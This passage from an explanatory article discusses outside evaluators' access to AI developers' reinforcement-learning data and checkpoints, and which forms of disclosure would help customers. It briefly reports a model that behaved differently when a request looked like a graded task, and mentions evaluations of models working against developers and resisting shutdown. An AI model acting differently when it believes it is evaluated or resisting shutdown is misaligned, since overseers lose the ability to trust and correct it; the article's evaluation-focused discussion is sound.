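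This resembles the experiment with Alice and Bob, except that nobody had deliberately trained the model to respond to a tag. Its behavior depended on whether a request looked like a graded task. An evaluator who sorted the RL data by subject would have missed this, even with access to every environment.

### What outside evaluators can see now

Outsiders have begun to get access to some RL data. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the agreements in detail. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that OpenAI seems to be the first company to bring in evaluators this way.

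| Organisation | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer's intentions, and whether training encouraged this | Relevant training data, evaluation results and checkpoints |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, attempts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The tests and their results, and selected models |
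| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access to model internals |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will also see the results of RL runs, with the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo and METR will therefore have much of what an outsider would need to study how RL changed a model.

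However, all four agreements are about alignment and safeguards, and nobody has been asked to test whether the data can predict performance on unfamiliar work. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and its six researchers have four months. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment.

The public will learn less than the evaluators. Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. An unfavourable finding is not by itself a valid reason for such a request, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. thezvi concludes that the agreements give evaluators much less access than employees have. For example, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to.

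Even so, such access could answer questions that no outside test can. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that evaluators need the training data to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. The same applies to tests of ability. An embedded evaluator could check whether Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and publish the answer without releasing the games.

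### Which form of disclosure would help most?

Take the company from the earlier example, whose model missed amendments to contracts, and suppose it could ask the developer about the RL data.

The company might learn from a summary of the environments that 2% of the tasks were legal work, with a search tool and a program that checked the final answer. The developer would lose little by sharing this, and it would reveal almost nothing that a model could use to cheat. It would help the company notice if legal work was missing altogether. But a summary by broad category wouldn't show whether a few of the tasks involved amendments. Even a few could matter, since in DataAlchemy about 15 examples in 100,000 were enough to teach a missing operation.

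The developer could instead answer queries about the nearest tasks without disclosing the tasks. The company would send a sample contract and learn, say, that 40 training tasks involved amended contracts and that the model solved 55% of them at the end of RL. The success rate would probably be more useful than the number of tasks, because it would show whether the model had learned anything from them.

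The replies from such a service would depend on how it measured similarity. A search by wording might match the car-wash question with questions about a trip to a coffee shop and report thousands of similar tasks, even though the correct answer to those is different. Competitors could also send thousands of queries to reconstruct the task list, so the developer would have to limit the number of queries. Customers would have to trust the replies unless an embedded evaluator checked a sample of them against the data.

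With the full data, the company's lawyers could read the 40 tasks. They might find that every amendment in them changed the notice period, which would warn them that the model may have learned to assume that amendments do this. Neither a summary nor a count of similar tasks would reveal the pattern. But developers have more reason to refuse full disclosure than any other form, and few customers would have time to search through perhaps millions of tasks.

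Access to checkpoints could fill a gap that all three forms leave. An evaluator with the model from just before RL could measure its pass@k on a task. In *Mirage or Method?*, pass@k was a better guide to the effects of unreliable rewards than contamination was. Early checkpoints from the RL run might help too. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) found that the most important changes to the weights follow a nearly straight line during training. Extrapolating from an early part of the run kept over 96% of the reasoning performance with up to 2.5 times less training. The tests covered 13 models and 10 algorithms.

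An evaluator could use this method to test an approximation of the finished model weeks before training ends. The method would probably work less well if the developer changed the mix of tasks partway through, as suppliers say developers do when the old tasks become too easy for a model.

Once the model is on sale, the company can run it on 40 amended contracts, as in the earlier example. For a task that the company can describe and grade, this takes less work than studying the training data and gives a more direct answer. The data would be most useful for choosing what else to test, such as a kind of amendment that the lawyers hadn't thought of and that none of the training tasks contained.
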